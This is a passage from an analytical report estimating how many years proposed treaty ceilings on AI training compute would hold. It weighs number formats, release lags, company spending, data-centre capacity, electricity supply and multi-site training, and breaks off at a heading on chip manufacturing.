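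Nesov had earlier expected 6 × 10^27 FLOP in 8-bit arithmetic for a run of that generation. Most of the difference could come from the number format. Older Nvidia chips are about twice as fast in 8-bit as in 16-bit, but by Nesov's figures the new Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast. At fivefold annual growth, a factor of 4.4 equals 11 months of headroom. If a treaty counted every operation equally, the same chips running for three months could stay well below the 10x ceiling in 16-bit but exceed it in 8-bit.

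### When a run starts, ends and becomes public

Epoch AI's growth trend uses release dates, because outsiders usually learn that a model exists when it is released. Training ends earlier than that. OpenAI, for example, finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it seven months later. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a seven-month lag means that the largest finished run used about 2.6 times as much compute as the largest publicly known run.

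A constant lag between the end of training and release leaves the growth rate unchanged but shortens the headroom. If governments set a ceiling at ten times the training compute of the largest released model, the table gives 17 months until the release of a model that reaches it. With GPT-4's lag, the training run for that model would end after about 10 months. A standard run lasts three months, so training would start after about seven months, and the developer would have to order the chips before then.

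The current lag is hard to estimate. Anthropic's newly published charts include three unreleased models, dated August, September and November 2026, so the oldest had been internal for about four months when Kaplan published the charts. Some of these models may never be released, and some may not be separate training runs. Nesov suspects that OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining existing models, and guesses that Fable 5.2 is a further-trained Fable 5. A model trained this way can approach a ceiling over several releases, without a single start date.

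A treaty would have to specify whether the ban covers runs already in progress when it takes effect. If it exempted them, developers could rush to start large runs beforehand. If it covered them, some developers might have to stop partway through, and the agreement would lose some of the political appeal of a high ceiling.

### A one-off delay

If every developer postpones its next run by the same amount and then resumes the old pace, the delay simply adds to the headroom:

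t = log(L ÷ C) ÷ log(g) + delay

Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the aim was to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that a thief could copy) and to improve its alignment. No security incident prompted the decision. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

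Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That fairly describes the effect on Anthropic, but the effect on a ceiling is much smaller. At fivefold yearly growth, frontier training compute rises by about 20% in six weeks, so even if the whole industry had waited, each ceiling would have been reached only six weeks later. Slowing yearly growth from 5x to 4.8x would delay reaching the 1,000x ceiling by about the same amount.

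If only one company waits, the gain could easily be zero. There is a gain only if Anthropic was on course to reach the ceiling first and doesn't catch up afterwards. A developer that starts two months late may have more chips by then and train a larger model than it had planned.

### A ceiling that rises

A ceiling need not stay fixed. If it rises by a factor of r each year, the frontier gains on it by a factor of only g ÷ r, and the formula becomes

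t = log(L ÷ C) ÷ (log(g) − log(r))

The best-known proposal of this kind is *The 0.2 OOMs/year target*, a 2023 post. It suggests limiting the growth of training runs to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year until 2050, which is 58% a year or a doubling every 18 months. The figure came from Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI. The post presents the limit as a shared goal, modelled on the 2°C target for global warming, and deliberately leaves open how governments would achieve it.

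If the three ceilings rose at that rate from the day of adoption, they would last this long:

| Growth per year | Rising 10x ceiling (years) | Rising 100x ceiling (years) | Rising 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 4x | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |
| 3x | 3.6 | 7.2 | 10.8 |
| 2.5x | 5.1 | 10.1 | 15.2 |
| 2x | 9.9 | 19.8 | 29.7 |
| 1.5x | never reached | never reached | never reached |

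The rise in the ceiling adds about 40% to the headroom if training compute grows fivefold a year, and doubles it if compute grows 2.5-fold. If growth fell below 58% a year, the ceiling would rise faster than the frontier, which would never reach it.

The 2023 proposal had no headroom. It set the limit at 10^24 FLOP for 2022 and raised it over time, to 6.3 × 10^24 in 2026 and 10^25 in 2027. GPT-4 exceeded the limit when it came out, and under this schedule OpenAI could not have released it until March 2029. A model trained with as much compute as Grok 4 would not be allowed until 2036, and one at the 10x ceiling not until 2041. The 1,000x ceiling is higher than any limit on the schedule, which ends in 2050 at 4 × 10^29 FLOP.

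The anchor date was deliberately early, because a limit that depends on the size of the frontier on the day of signing gives anyone who wants a looser limit a reason to stall. Ceilings set as a multiple of the frontier have the same problem. If the frontier grows fivefold a year, a year of stalling makes the ceiling five times higher. A fixed anchor date removes that incentive, but slow negotiations then use up the headroom. One commenter on the post objected that an anchor before GPT-4 would make adoption much less likely, because every other developer would have to accept second-class status until 2029. A high ceiling with a recent anchor date would largely avoid this objection. December 2026 would be reasonable if the largest developers disclosed their totals.

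Another commenter worried that if the limit rose more slowly than chips improved, anyone willing to break the rules could use a growing stock of computing power. The commenter accepted that doubling the limit every 18 months mostly addressed this concern, because that is slightly faster than Moore's law, under which the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. It addresses less of the concern now, because the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter doubles every nine months.

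*The 0.2 OOMs/year target* also proposes a stricter measure, the "effective training footprint". It includes the compute that went into any earlier model a developer builds on, so continued pretraining would not reset the total. It also multiplies the total whenever a new method makes training more efficient. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the rate assumed in MIRI's draft treaty, then fivefold yearly growth in raw compute becomes fifteenfold growth in footprint. The three ceilings would then last only about 1, 2 and 3 years, even with their yearly rise.

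### What extrapolation cannot show

All these figures depend on continued growth. Epoch AI offers its 4x to 5x rate as a starting point for forecasts, before any adjustment for bottlenecks or speed-ups. The unadjusted rate may be good enough for forecasts of one or two years, but sustaining it for four or five would require enormous resources.

If training compute grew fivefold a year and costs rose 3.5x a year from Grok 4's estimated $490 million, a developer would reach the 100x ceiling in the spring of 2028 with a run costing about $18 billion. It would reach the 1,000x ceiling in late 2029 with a run costing about $100 billion. The 1,000x run would need more than 100 times the computing capacity of the largest data centre known to Epoch AI, which has 1.5 million H100-equivalents.

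A trend line does not show whether investors will pay for such a run, whether utilities can power it, whether factories can make the chips in time or whether a developer would want to do it. Transformer notes that Grok 4 had more pretraining data than any earlier model, yet reviewers did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

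## Evidence from company spending

The leading developers can already afford a training run at the 10x ceiling. It would cost about $10 billion at current rents for AI chips, and OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on computing in 2026. A run at the 100x ceiling would cost nearly twice that budget today, but perhaps only $30 billion by late 2029 if computing keeps getting cheaper. A run at the 1,000x ceiling would cost almost $1 trillion at today's rents, so a lack of money could hold developers back for much longer.

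### What a run at each ceiling would cost

A standard run at the baseline takes about 350 million H100-hours, and each successive ceiling raises that tenfold. Epoch AI priced Grok 4 at about $2 per chip-hour, but rental prices have risen since. According to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026), customers of specialised AI cloud companies paid $2.74 in mid-October, while the median advertised price was $3.53.

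| Ceiling | H100-hours | Cost now at $2 | Cost now at $2.74 | Date at fivefold growth | Cost then, from $2 | Cost then, from $2.74 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 3.5 billion | $7 billion | $9.5 billion | spring 2028 | $4 billion | $5 billion |
| 100x | 35 billion | $70 billion | $95 billion | autumn 2029 | $22 billion | $30 billion |
| 1,000x | 350 billion | $700 billion | $950 billion | early 2031 | $125 billion | $170 billion |

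The dates assume that growth starts in December 2026 and that nobody has yet done a run larger than Grok 4. The last two columns assume that each year a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing as the year before. These costs are higher than the $18 billion and $100 billion in the simple extrapolation above, partly because of the higher rents and partly because the standard run assumes that chips work less efficiently than Epoch's figures for Grok 4 imply. The costs cover only chip time for the run itself, not staff or experiments.

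The fall in costs is less certain than the table suggests. The 1.49x figure comes from purchase prices, but rental prices have risen this year. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reported in May that the price of a GPU-hour had risen about 30% since the start of the year. Newer chips are no cheaper to rent for the same amount of compute. In late November a B200, one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). Since a Blackwell chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 16-bit arithmetic, that is $3.80 per H100-equivalent, more than an H100 costs to rent. While chips are scarce, their owners can keep the benefit of better hardware by charging higher rents.

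Rental prices are also slightly unrealistic for the larger runs, because nobody has 16 million spare H100-equivalents to rent out for three months. A developer or its cloud partner would have to buy them. Based on Epoch AI's price data, Nvidia's GB200 costs around $15,000 per H100-equivalent, so the chips alone would cost about $24 billion for the 10x ceiling, $240 billion for the 100x ceiling and $2.4 trillion for the 1,000x ceiling. Chips should be cheaper by the projected dates, which would lower these totals to about $13 billion, $76 billion and $430 billion. The owner can use the chips for years after the run, so most of this spending isn't a cost of training, but somebody has to finance all of it up front.

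### How fast developers' spending has grown

The cost of the most expensive known training run has risen more slowly than the 3.5x a year that Epoch AI estimates for frontier training. In *The price of the frontier*, Poleg charts this cost using Epoch's database and finds a roughly tenfold rise since GPT-4. That is 2.7x a year over the 28 months from GPT-4 to Grok 4, or 2x a year over the 40 months from GPT-4 to July 2026, when the chart ends. The 2x figure is probably too low, since the database has little on the costs of recent closed models.

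Whole companies' computing budgets are better documented, especially now that Anthropic has filed to go public. Josh You finds in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has grown about 3x a year. Epoch AI cites testimony in which Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, put its compute bill for 2026 at $50 billion, triple the 2025 figure.

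Some of Anthropic's increase in spending reflects higher prices. The company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second. It mainly blames compute bought at short notice, which costs significantly more than compute under its multi-year contracts (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) puts these purchases at $5 billion, about half of the quarter's compute bill. One such deal, with xAI, costs up to $15 billion a year for a data centre of about 300,000 H100-equivalents and part of a second one. At that price, the first data centre alone would cost $5.70 per H100-equivalent hour, so the true rate is lower because the deal also covers part of the second.

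Even so, at $2.74 an hour, a run at the 10x ceiling would cost only about a fifth of OpenAI's 2026 compute budget, or a quarter of what Anthropic would spend in a year at its third-quarter rate.

Revenue has kept up so far. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annual revenue rate rose from $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion by August. (The sum mixes accounting methods, because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud platforms, while OpenAI counts only its own share.) Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, against operating expenses of $17.5 billion, including $2 billion of non-cash charges for an employee donation programme. It could therefore roughly maintain its present spending without new investors. OpenAI is in a weaker position. Its second-quarter loss grew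 faster than its revenue, according to TNW's *Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time last quarter*.

### The cloud companies behind them

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing, so their growth depends on what cloud companies are willing to build. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital expenditure of Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. It exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. The companies' forecasts for the full year total $720 to $740 billion, almost three times what they spent in 2024, which means growth of about 70% a year.

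None of the 2027 forecasts that Fitzgerald quotes includes a number. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Google expects a significant increase. Fitzgerald thinks combined spending of $1 trillion is likely, which would be growth of about 37%, or about half the recent rate. Another year of 70% growth would take the total to about $1.24 trillion.

The four cloud companies have nearly used up the cash their businesses generate. Over the past year they had $62 billion left after capital expenditure, 70% less than the year before, and in the latest quarter Amazon, Google and Meta all spent more than they took in. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* includes a June projection that capital expenditure at the four companies and Oracle would overtake their combined operating cash flow in that quarter. Further growth in spending has to be funded by higher earnings or borrowing. Some of the borrowing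 is already off the companies' own books. Meta, for example, is putting up only 20% of the expected $41 billion cost of data centres in Louisiana and Texas, which it will lease from 2028 and 2029.

Microsoft cut its 2026 spending forecast by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity.

### Three investment cases

If a dollar continues to buy 1.49 times as much computing each year, the headroom formula gives the following:

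| Spending on the largest run | Growth in spending | Growth in compute | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its recent pace | 3.5x | 5.2x | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Grows like cloud companies' capex | 1.7x | 2.5x | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.4 |
| Stays flat | 1x | 1.49x | 5.8 | 11.5 | 17.3 |

The flat-spending case depends entirely on the 1.49x estimate, which is shaky. It comes from only 12 quarters of sales, and Epoch AI gives a 90% interval of 1.36x to 1.66x. Across that interval, the 1,000x ceiling is 14 to 22 years away if spending stays flat, but only 3.9 to 4.4 years away if spending keeps growing at its recent pace. The gains were also uneven, at 23% for chips bought in 2024 and 91% for those bought in 2025. Epoch's measure multiplies a chip's peak speed by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that improves only in 4-bit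 arithmetic scores higher even though a 16-bit training run goes no faster on it.

If rental prices stayed the same and renters got no benefit from better chips, compute would grow only as fast as spending. The three ceilings would then provide 1.8, 3.7 and 5.5 years of headroom if spending kept growing at its recent pace, and 4.3, 8.7 and 13 years if it grew 70% a year. If spending stayed flat, training runs would never reach any of the ceilings.

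A bigger problem with the flat case is that, like the other two, it starts from a run that would cost about $1 billion to repeat today and assumes that developers spend a constant share of their budgets on the largest run. OpenAI's compute budget is already about fifty times that cost. A developer that held its budget at $50 billion but put a fifth of it into one run could afford to reach the 10x ceiling now, the 100x ceiling in less than six years and the 1,000x ceiling in about eleven and a half. A stall in investment alone would therefore not keep a determined developer below the 10x ceiling.

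### Whether investment will keep growing

People who expect the growth to continue can point to the past three years. OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025 and then grew faster still. You and Bye suggest that each new level of capability may open up a new market, so revenue could keep rising as long as the models improve. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, argues in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) that cheaper AI makes more uses worthwhile, so greater efficiency increases total demand and the extra revenue pays for more infrastructure. Friar has an obvious interest in this being true and offers no spending figures, but revenue growth so far is consistent with her argument.

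Lenders have also provided money before the revenue arrives. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes nearly $50 billion of debt behind a building programme that Anthropic announced when its revenue was less than $9 billion a year. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's AI chips. A separate company borrows the money, buys the chips, leases them to Anthropic for five years and repays the lenders from the lease payments. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip designer Broadcom covers most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. The remaining $15.2 billion pays for data centres, with similar support from Google. Epoch concludes that finance is unlikely to be the first limit on frontier computing in the near term.

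That conclusion seems right for the next year or two, but I would not stretch it much further.

Investors without Broadcom's support, who are repaid after the others, demanded 8.5% interest instead of 5.75%. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the scheme to more than 20 gigawatts by 2028. On the same terms, guarantors would have to guarantee about $600 billion. They would also be least able to pay when lenders most needed them to, because a slump in AI would cut Broadcom's and Google's own sales.

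The first argument for a stall is that 2026 may have been a one-off. You and Bye note that OpenAI's revenue grew more than tenfold after ChatGPT appeared and then slowed to 3x a year. Coding agents, which drove much of this year's growth, could follow the same course. Anthropic's revenue grew 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third, though 47% a quarter is still more than fourfold a year. Competition also puts pressure on revenue. Price cuts and discounts cost Anthropic about $600 million of revenue between those quarters, and TNW reports that OpenAI lowered prices on two models after business customers moved some work to cheaper Chinese ones.

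Anthropic's obligations are much less flexible than its income. Nolan reports that the company has committed to spend about $895 billion, roughly 13 times its annual revenue at the third-quarter rate, and has $147 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Most of its revenue comes from usage charges, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026), and customers can cut usage faster than Anthropic can cancel a data centre.

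The size of the economy limits spending growth even if the optimists are right about demand. If OpenAI's compute spending tripled every year from $50 billion, it would reach $4 trillion in 2030, more than five times what the four cloud companies plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI calculates that once the leading developers use most of the world's AI computing, fourfold annual growth would require total AI investment to more than double every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI considers that feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

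Forecasts that sound extravagant often imply much slower growth than this. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world's compute by 2028*, expects more than $10 trillion of AI investment by the end of the decade, and discusses whether the borrowing could raise interest rates enough to bankrupt some governments. If annual investment started at about $1 trillion in 2026, growth of 35% a year would bring the cumulative total to about $10 trillion by 2030. If spending on the largest runs also grew at that rate, the three ceilings would be 3.3, 6.6 and 10 years away.

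Spending will most plausibly keep growing at its recent pace for about two years, which existing contracts and credit largely support, and then grow more slowly. If growth then fell to 70% a year, developers would reach the 10x ceiling in 1.4 years, the 100x ceiling in 3.4 and the 1,000x ceiling in 5.9. If spending instead stopped growing after two years, they would still reach the 10x ceiling in 1.4 years, but would take 5.3 years to reach the 100x ceiling and about 11 to reach the 1,000x ceiling.

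## Evidence from data centres and electricity supply

A developer that can pay for a training run at the 10x ceiling could nearly house it too. A standard run at that ceiling needs 1.6 million H100s, and Colossus 2, a data centre in Memphis owned by SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has computing capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million. A standard run at the 100x ceiling needs about four times the capacity of the largest planned site. Whether anyone can build on that scale depends heavily on electricity supply.

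### How outsiders measure a data centre

Most of the public figures come from a survey of 99 AI data centres by Epoch AI. Its researchers find sites through news reports, company announcements and satellite images. They then estimate each site's IT power, which is the electricity its computing equipment can draw, not counting cooling. Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, so the cooling equipment outside a building is a good guide to what is inside. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

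IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The researchers' model puts the towers' cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts (MW), almost exactly what the water flow stated in a permit implies.

Permits for backup diesel generators also help researchers estimate a site's power capacity, because developers usually need an air-quality permit for these generators and often install enough to power the whole site. If the number of chips is known, researchers can multiply it by the server power per chip, which is more reliable than counting cooling fans. The two methods can be compared at Colossus 2, which had 121 chillers in September 2025, enough for about 200 MW. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* reports that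 SpaceX's stock-market filing lists the first cluster there at 110,000 chips and about 210 MW.

An estimate of IT power should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth about 80% of the time. At fivefold yearly growth, a 1.4-fold error is equivalent to two and a half months of growth. Computing capacity is harder to estimate, because researchers rarely know which chips a building holds and have to infer them from what its owner was buying at the time. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on October 30, 2026, the projection for a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, fell from 3.7 million H100-equivalents to 2.3 million because the researchers had changed their assumptions about its chips.

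The survey covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity (90% interval 30% to 79%). It is weakest on sites below 100 MW and on countries that don't publish permits, and some Amazon buildings have no visible cooling fans. These gaps matter less for a ceiling than for a census, since the largest sites are the hardest to hide. A more serious problem is that photographs can't show who is using the chips or whether they are all working on one run. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* adds that the published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, which makes the estimates harder to reproduce.

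### What the largest sites could train

Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is growth of 3.3x a year. The estimate rests on ten data points, and simulating errors in the data gave growth rates from 2.3x to 5.1x a year.

| Site | Date | H100-equivalents | IT power | FLOP in a standard run | Days to reach the 10x ceiling |
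|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Stargate Abilene | December 2026 | 1.02 million | 824 MW | 3.2 × 10^27 | 142 |
| Colossus 2 | December 2026 | 1.48 million | 1,246 MW | 4.6 × 10^27 | 98 |
| Colossus 2 | early 2027 (projected) | 1.82 million | 1,531 MW | 5.7 × 10^27 | 79 |
| Meta's Hyperion | early 2028 (projected) | 4.14 million | 1,632 MW | 1.3 × 10^28 | 35 |

Colossus 2 had 946 MW and 1.1 million H100-equivalents in June, so it has grown by about a third in half a year. If SpaceXAI used the whole site for a single training run, the run would reach the 10x ceiling in a little over three months, but SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

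The Hyperion row needs a caveat, because the survey counts H100-equivalents by speed in 8-bit arithmetic, while the standard run assumes 16-bit. This makes no difference for most current chips, which speed up as much in 8-bit as the H100 does. But Hyperion is expected to need less than half as much power per H100-equivalent as Colossus 2, which suggests a newer chip such as Nvidia's Rubin. By Nesov's figures, Rubin's gain from 8-bit is about twice as large as the H100's. If Meta fills Hyperion with Rubins, a 90-day run in 16-bit would come to only about 6 × 10^27 FLOP, barely over the 10x ceiling. In 8-bit, which Epoch AI believes most frontier runs now use, the same chips would do 2.5 × 10^28 FLOP in 90 days and reach the 100x ceiling in six months, in the middle of 2028, more than a year ahead of the trend.

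Other developers are not far behind. Lee (2025), writing for Epoch AI, expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 GPT-4-sized training runs a month by the end of 2027. That would be about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP a month, close to the 10x ceiling. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* now lists the site for completion in the second quarter of 2028, with a capacity of 2,263 MW, the most of any planned site in the survey.

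According to Epoch AI, a gigawatt-scale site takes about 2.1 years to build, measured from when land clearing becomes visible until the facility's total power, including cooling, reaches one gigawatt (GW). Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* gave a range of 1 to 3.6 years for individual projects in November 2025. SpaceXAI took less than 16 months to get Colossus 2 from bare ground to 946 MW of IT power, while Meta started clearing land for Hyperion in December 2024 and will probably need three years to open the first phase.

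Almost any gigawatt site that opens before the end of 2028 is already under construction or about to be. Epoch AI expected nothing much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, but Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* finds no concrete evidence that the Louisiana site alone will do so. Meta has requested 1.8 GW of grid power there.

Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argued in 2025 that such projects would get slower as they grew, because investors want to see returns from one step before they pay for the next. Each tenfold increase in a developer's computing would add about a year to the wait. The argument is reasonable, but the article predicted that Hyperion would have a cluster of more than 1.5 GW in late 2029 or 2030, about two years later than the current projection.

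### How much power each ceiling needs

Colossus 2 draws 0.84 kilowatts of IT power per H100-equivalent. At that rate, standard runs at the three ceilings would need about 1.4, 14 and 140 GW.

More efficient hardware and longer training runs lower these numbers. The energy efficiency of AI hardware has been improving by roughly 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, and doubling a run's length to 180 days halves the number of chips it needs. The dates below assume fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4's level in December 2026.

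| Ceiling | IT power at Colossus 2's efficiency | Date reached on trend | IT power at that date | With a 180-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 1.4 GW | spring 2028 | 0.8 GW | 0.4 GW |
| 100x | 14 GW | autumn 2029 | 5 GW | 2.6 GW |
| 1,000x | 140 GW | early 2031 | 32 GW | 16 GW |

Cooling and other overheads add another 20% to 40%.

The 99 sites in the survey have a combined 15.7 GW of IT power, only slightly more than a 100x run would need today. A 1,000x run on today's chips would use about 290 terawatt-hours in 90 days. According to Brookings' *Global energy demands within the AI regulatory landscape*, the world's data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours in all of 2024.

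Some training runs may not benefit from the efficiency gains. If Hyperion uses Rubin chips, it would need about as much power as Colossus 2 for each unit of 16-bit computing, and its whole efficiency advantage would come from 8-bit computing. A developer that trained only in 16-bit would then stay near the second column of the table for at least one more generation of chips.

### What delays new power

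The American shortage is mostly a shortage of grid connections. Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can’t plug in* explains that before grid operators connect a new data centre or power plant, they must study how it would change flows around the network and whether the network needs upgrades. The median wait for a power plant has risen from less than 20 months in 2005 to 55 months. Data-centre requests above 200 MW take more than 55 months, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*. The think tank CSIS reported waits of up to seven years in Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market. CSIS's *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance* also found in March 2025 that the big cloud companies couldn't get enough electricity for the chips they already had. In July 2025, Anthropic, which has an interest in faster permits,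 blamed "lengthy, patchwork regulatory processes".

The usual way around the queue is to generate power on site. xAI rented portable gas generators for its first Memphis data centre. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) notes that the company got a 140 MW data centre running in 122 days. For Colossus 2, xAI put gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi, possibly because approval was quicker there.

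It is unclear how far off-grid power for AI data centres can scale. In October 2025 Epoch AI knew of no planned AI data centre with more than a gigawatt of off-grid power, since a plant of that size would need something like its own large gas pipeline. Three months later, Uptime Intelligence's *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026) found that the largest proposals were for campuses of several gigawatts that developers intended to power off-grid. Many of these are only proposals, though, and turbine makers' order books are full for years ahead.

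Local opposition is growing as well. Levels of nitrogen dioxide, which aggravates lung disease, rose sharply in Memphis neighbourhoods near Colossus 1 after the turbines went in. Wholesale electricity prices in mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states were 76% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, and Ostrovsky cites an independent monitor who attributes up to a quarter of the rise to data centres. Some places have passed moratoria on new data centres, and the moratoria are now the subject of lawsuits, according to a headline in Faster, Please!'s *FP Week in Review 46*. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) lists political opposition, grid capacity and permitting rules as tightening constraints.

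However, developers can afford expensive electricity and will accept it if it comes sooner. A gigawatt of IT capacity costs about $38 billion to build and equip. Running it at full capacity for a year would cost less than $2 billion in electricity, even at 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, which is around the top of the range for US prices since 2000.

The record so far favours the optimists. Queues delay ordinary projects much more than flagship ones. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the largest site's power capacity had doubled every ten months since mid-2024 (2.3x a year), even as complaints about queues peaked. SpaceXAI started clearing land for Colossus 2 in the month before CSIS published its seven-year figure.

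That record extends only to about one gigawatt, however. John Ketchum, who runs NextEra, the largest US utility, has said that some sites could readily accommodate a gigawatt but that 5 GW would take some work. The largest US power station has a capacity of around 7 GW, and the country's highest-capacity transmission lines carry 6 to 7 GW over long distances. A site for a 100x run in 2029 would be near these limits, and no single site could plausibly supply a 1,000x run in 2031.

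### Training across several sites

A developer can avoid the limits on any one site by splitting a training run across several sites. The simplest method is data parallelism, in which each site holds a full copy of the model and uses its share of each batch of training data to calculate how the parameters should change. The sites then exchange and combine these changes and update every copy before starting the next batch.

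The difficulty is that the chips may have to wait while the sites exchange data. Epoch AI worked through a 10 GW example, with 23 data centres next to existing gas plants in the eastern United States, each with 300 to 800 MW to spare, joined by 4,800 km of optical fibre. The run would take 5 × 10^28 FLOP over about 100 days, which happens to be exactly the 100x ceiling. (It needs less power than the 14 GW above mainly because it assumes 8-bit arithmetic.)

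The model in the example has 72 trillion parameters and trains on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion. That makes about 1.8 million updates, or one every 4.8 seconds. To keep the delay below 5%, each exchange has to finish within a quarter of a second. Light travels the length of the fibre in only 24 milliseconds, so the volume of data is a much harder constraint than distance. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits per second, 30 times the capacity of a major transatlantic cable.

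The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of constructing the data centres. That construction cost excludes chips, which would cost about another $150 billion.

Developers have already split training across sites on a smaller scale. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centres about 1,000 km apart, and Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) gives GPT-4.5 as an example of one company coordinating a run across many sites. Reinforcement learning should be even easier to distribute, because chips can generate attempts at tasks without constantly exchanging data.

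A long network has more places to fail, every site needs its own permits, and the owners of those 23 gas plants may have other plans for their spare capacity. Most developers would rather have one big campus, and Epoch AI expects them to turn to networks mainly above 10 GW. But the option of using a network makes power much less of a barrier. One study found that the US grid could supply 76 GW to new data centres if they cut their use for about 22 hours a year during peak demand. A 1,000x run in 2031 would need 38 to 45 GW, including cooling.

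All of this requires dedicated fibre between large data centres. Volunteers can also train models together over the ordinary internet, and the computing used in their runs is growing about 20x a year, but Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* considers them unlikely to gather enough for a frontier run this decade.

A training run split across several sites would be hard for treaty inspectors to detect, because no single site would look unusual. Inspectors could count every data-centre building in satellite images and still not know that 23 of them were training one model.

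### Years that a power shortage would add

Colossus 2 could do 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP in a standard run today. If the power available to the largest run grows by a factor p each year and efficiency improves by 40%, the headroom formula becomes

t = log(L ÷ 4.6 × 10^27) ÷ log(1.4 × p)

Power supply would delay training runs from reaching a ceiling only if securing enough electricity took longer than the 1.4, 2.9 or 4.3 years, depending on the ceiling, that the trend in training compute implies.

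Forecasts of p differ widely. A joint report by Epoch AI and EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, forecasts that a leading training run will need more than 4 GW by 2030, according to Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training*. Ostrovsky forecasts 10 GW by the end of the decade if trends continue. The table treats both figures as IT power at the end of 2030.

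| Yearly growth in power for the largest run | Basis | 10x ceiling (years) | 100x ceiling (years) | 1,000x ceiling (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3x | largest site since mid-2024 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 4.3 |
| 1.7x | 10 GW by end of 2030 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 5.5 |
| 1.5x | largest site planned for 2028 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 6.3 |
| 1.3x | 4 GW by end of 2030 | 1.4 | 3.8 | 7.5 |

A power shortage would therefore cause no delay in reaching the 10x ceiling, a delay of at most about a year for the 100x ceiling, and a delay of one to three years for the 1,000x ceiling. Developers could recover about a year of any delay by training for 180 days, which would eliminate the delay for the 100x ceiling.

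The 1.5x row is the best supported because it is based on a site Microsoft is already building. But it describes single sites, and developers that link several should have more power for a training run, so the most likely delay is a few months at the 100x ceiling and one to two years at the 1,000x ceiling. If linking sites proved impractical and no site ever exceeded 5 GW, a standard run would take almost ten years to reach the 1,000x ceiling.

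Forecasts for total supply leave more room than forecasts for single runs. ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) cites a RAND projection that AI data centres worldwide may need up to 327 GW by 2030. A 1,000x run would take about an eighth of that. The EPRI report forecasts just over 50 GW for AI in the United States by the same year. The same run would use most of that, leaving little for serving customers or doing research.

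## Evidence from chip sales and manufacturing

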